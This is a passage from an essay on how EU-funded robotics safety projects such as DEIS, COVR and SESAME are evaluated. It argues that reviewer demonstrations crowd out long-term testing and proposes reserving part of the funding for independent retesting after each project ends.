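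Project reports are much better at recording output. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on DEIS lists 35 peer-reviewed papers and says the partners achieved every milestone. When reviewers asked them to plan more carefully for the use of their results, the partners described 20 outcomes in one-page success stories. The report shows that they delivered what they had promised, but milestones written before the project began cannot show whether the work made any machine safer.

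Not every research grant should have to produce an approved product. A regulator's decision can take longer than the project, and public money is well spent on ideas that a company would consider too risky. Consortia also publish methods that companies might keep to themselves. For example, any robot owner can use COVR's protocols for free, and a hospital can run the tests without knowing anything about the project.

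Consortium partners still have more incentive to stage a demonstration than to test a system over thousands of hours of ordinary operation. A demonstration for reviewers takes an afternoon and can help the partners win their next grant, while the longer test takes years, produces few papers and may reveal an embarrassing fault. Even partners who care about safety will tend to choose the demonstration, because their staff contracts end with the grant.

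Funders could hold back a tenth of a project's money, about €700,000 in SESAME's case, for testing after the project ends. Part of it could pay an outside team to retest the tools two years later, using faults that the developers had not seen. The rest could pay the pilot sites to keep the robots running and record every intervention. The consortium might have to drop one of its five pilots to afford this, but four pilots with two more years of records would provide much better evidence than five demonstrations.

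The sites would also have to want to keep the robots. A hospital that depends on its delivery robot has a reason to keep it working and report its faults. If the maker has only borrowed a corridor for the pilot, it will probably remove the robot when the project ends.
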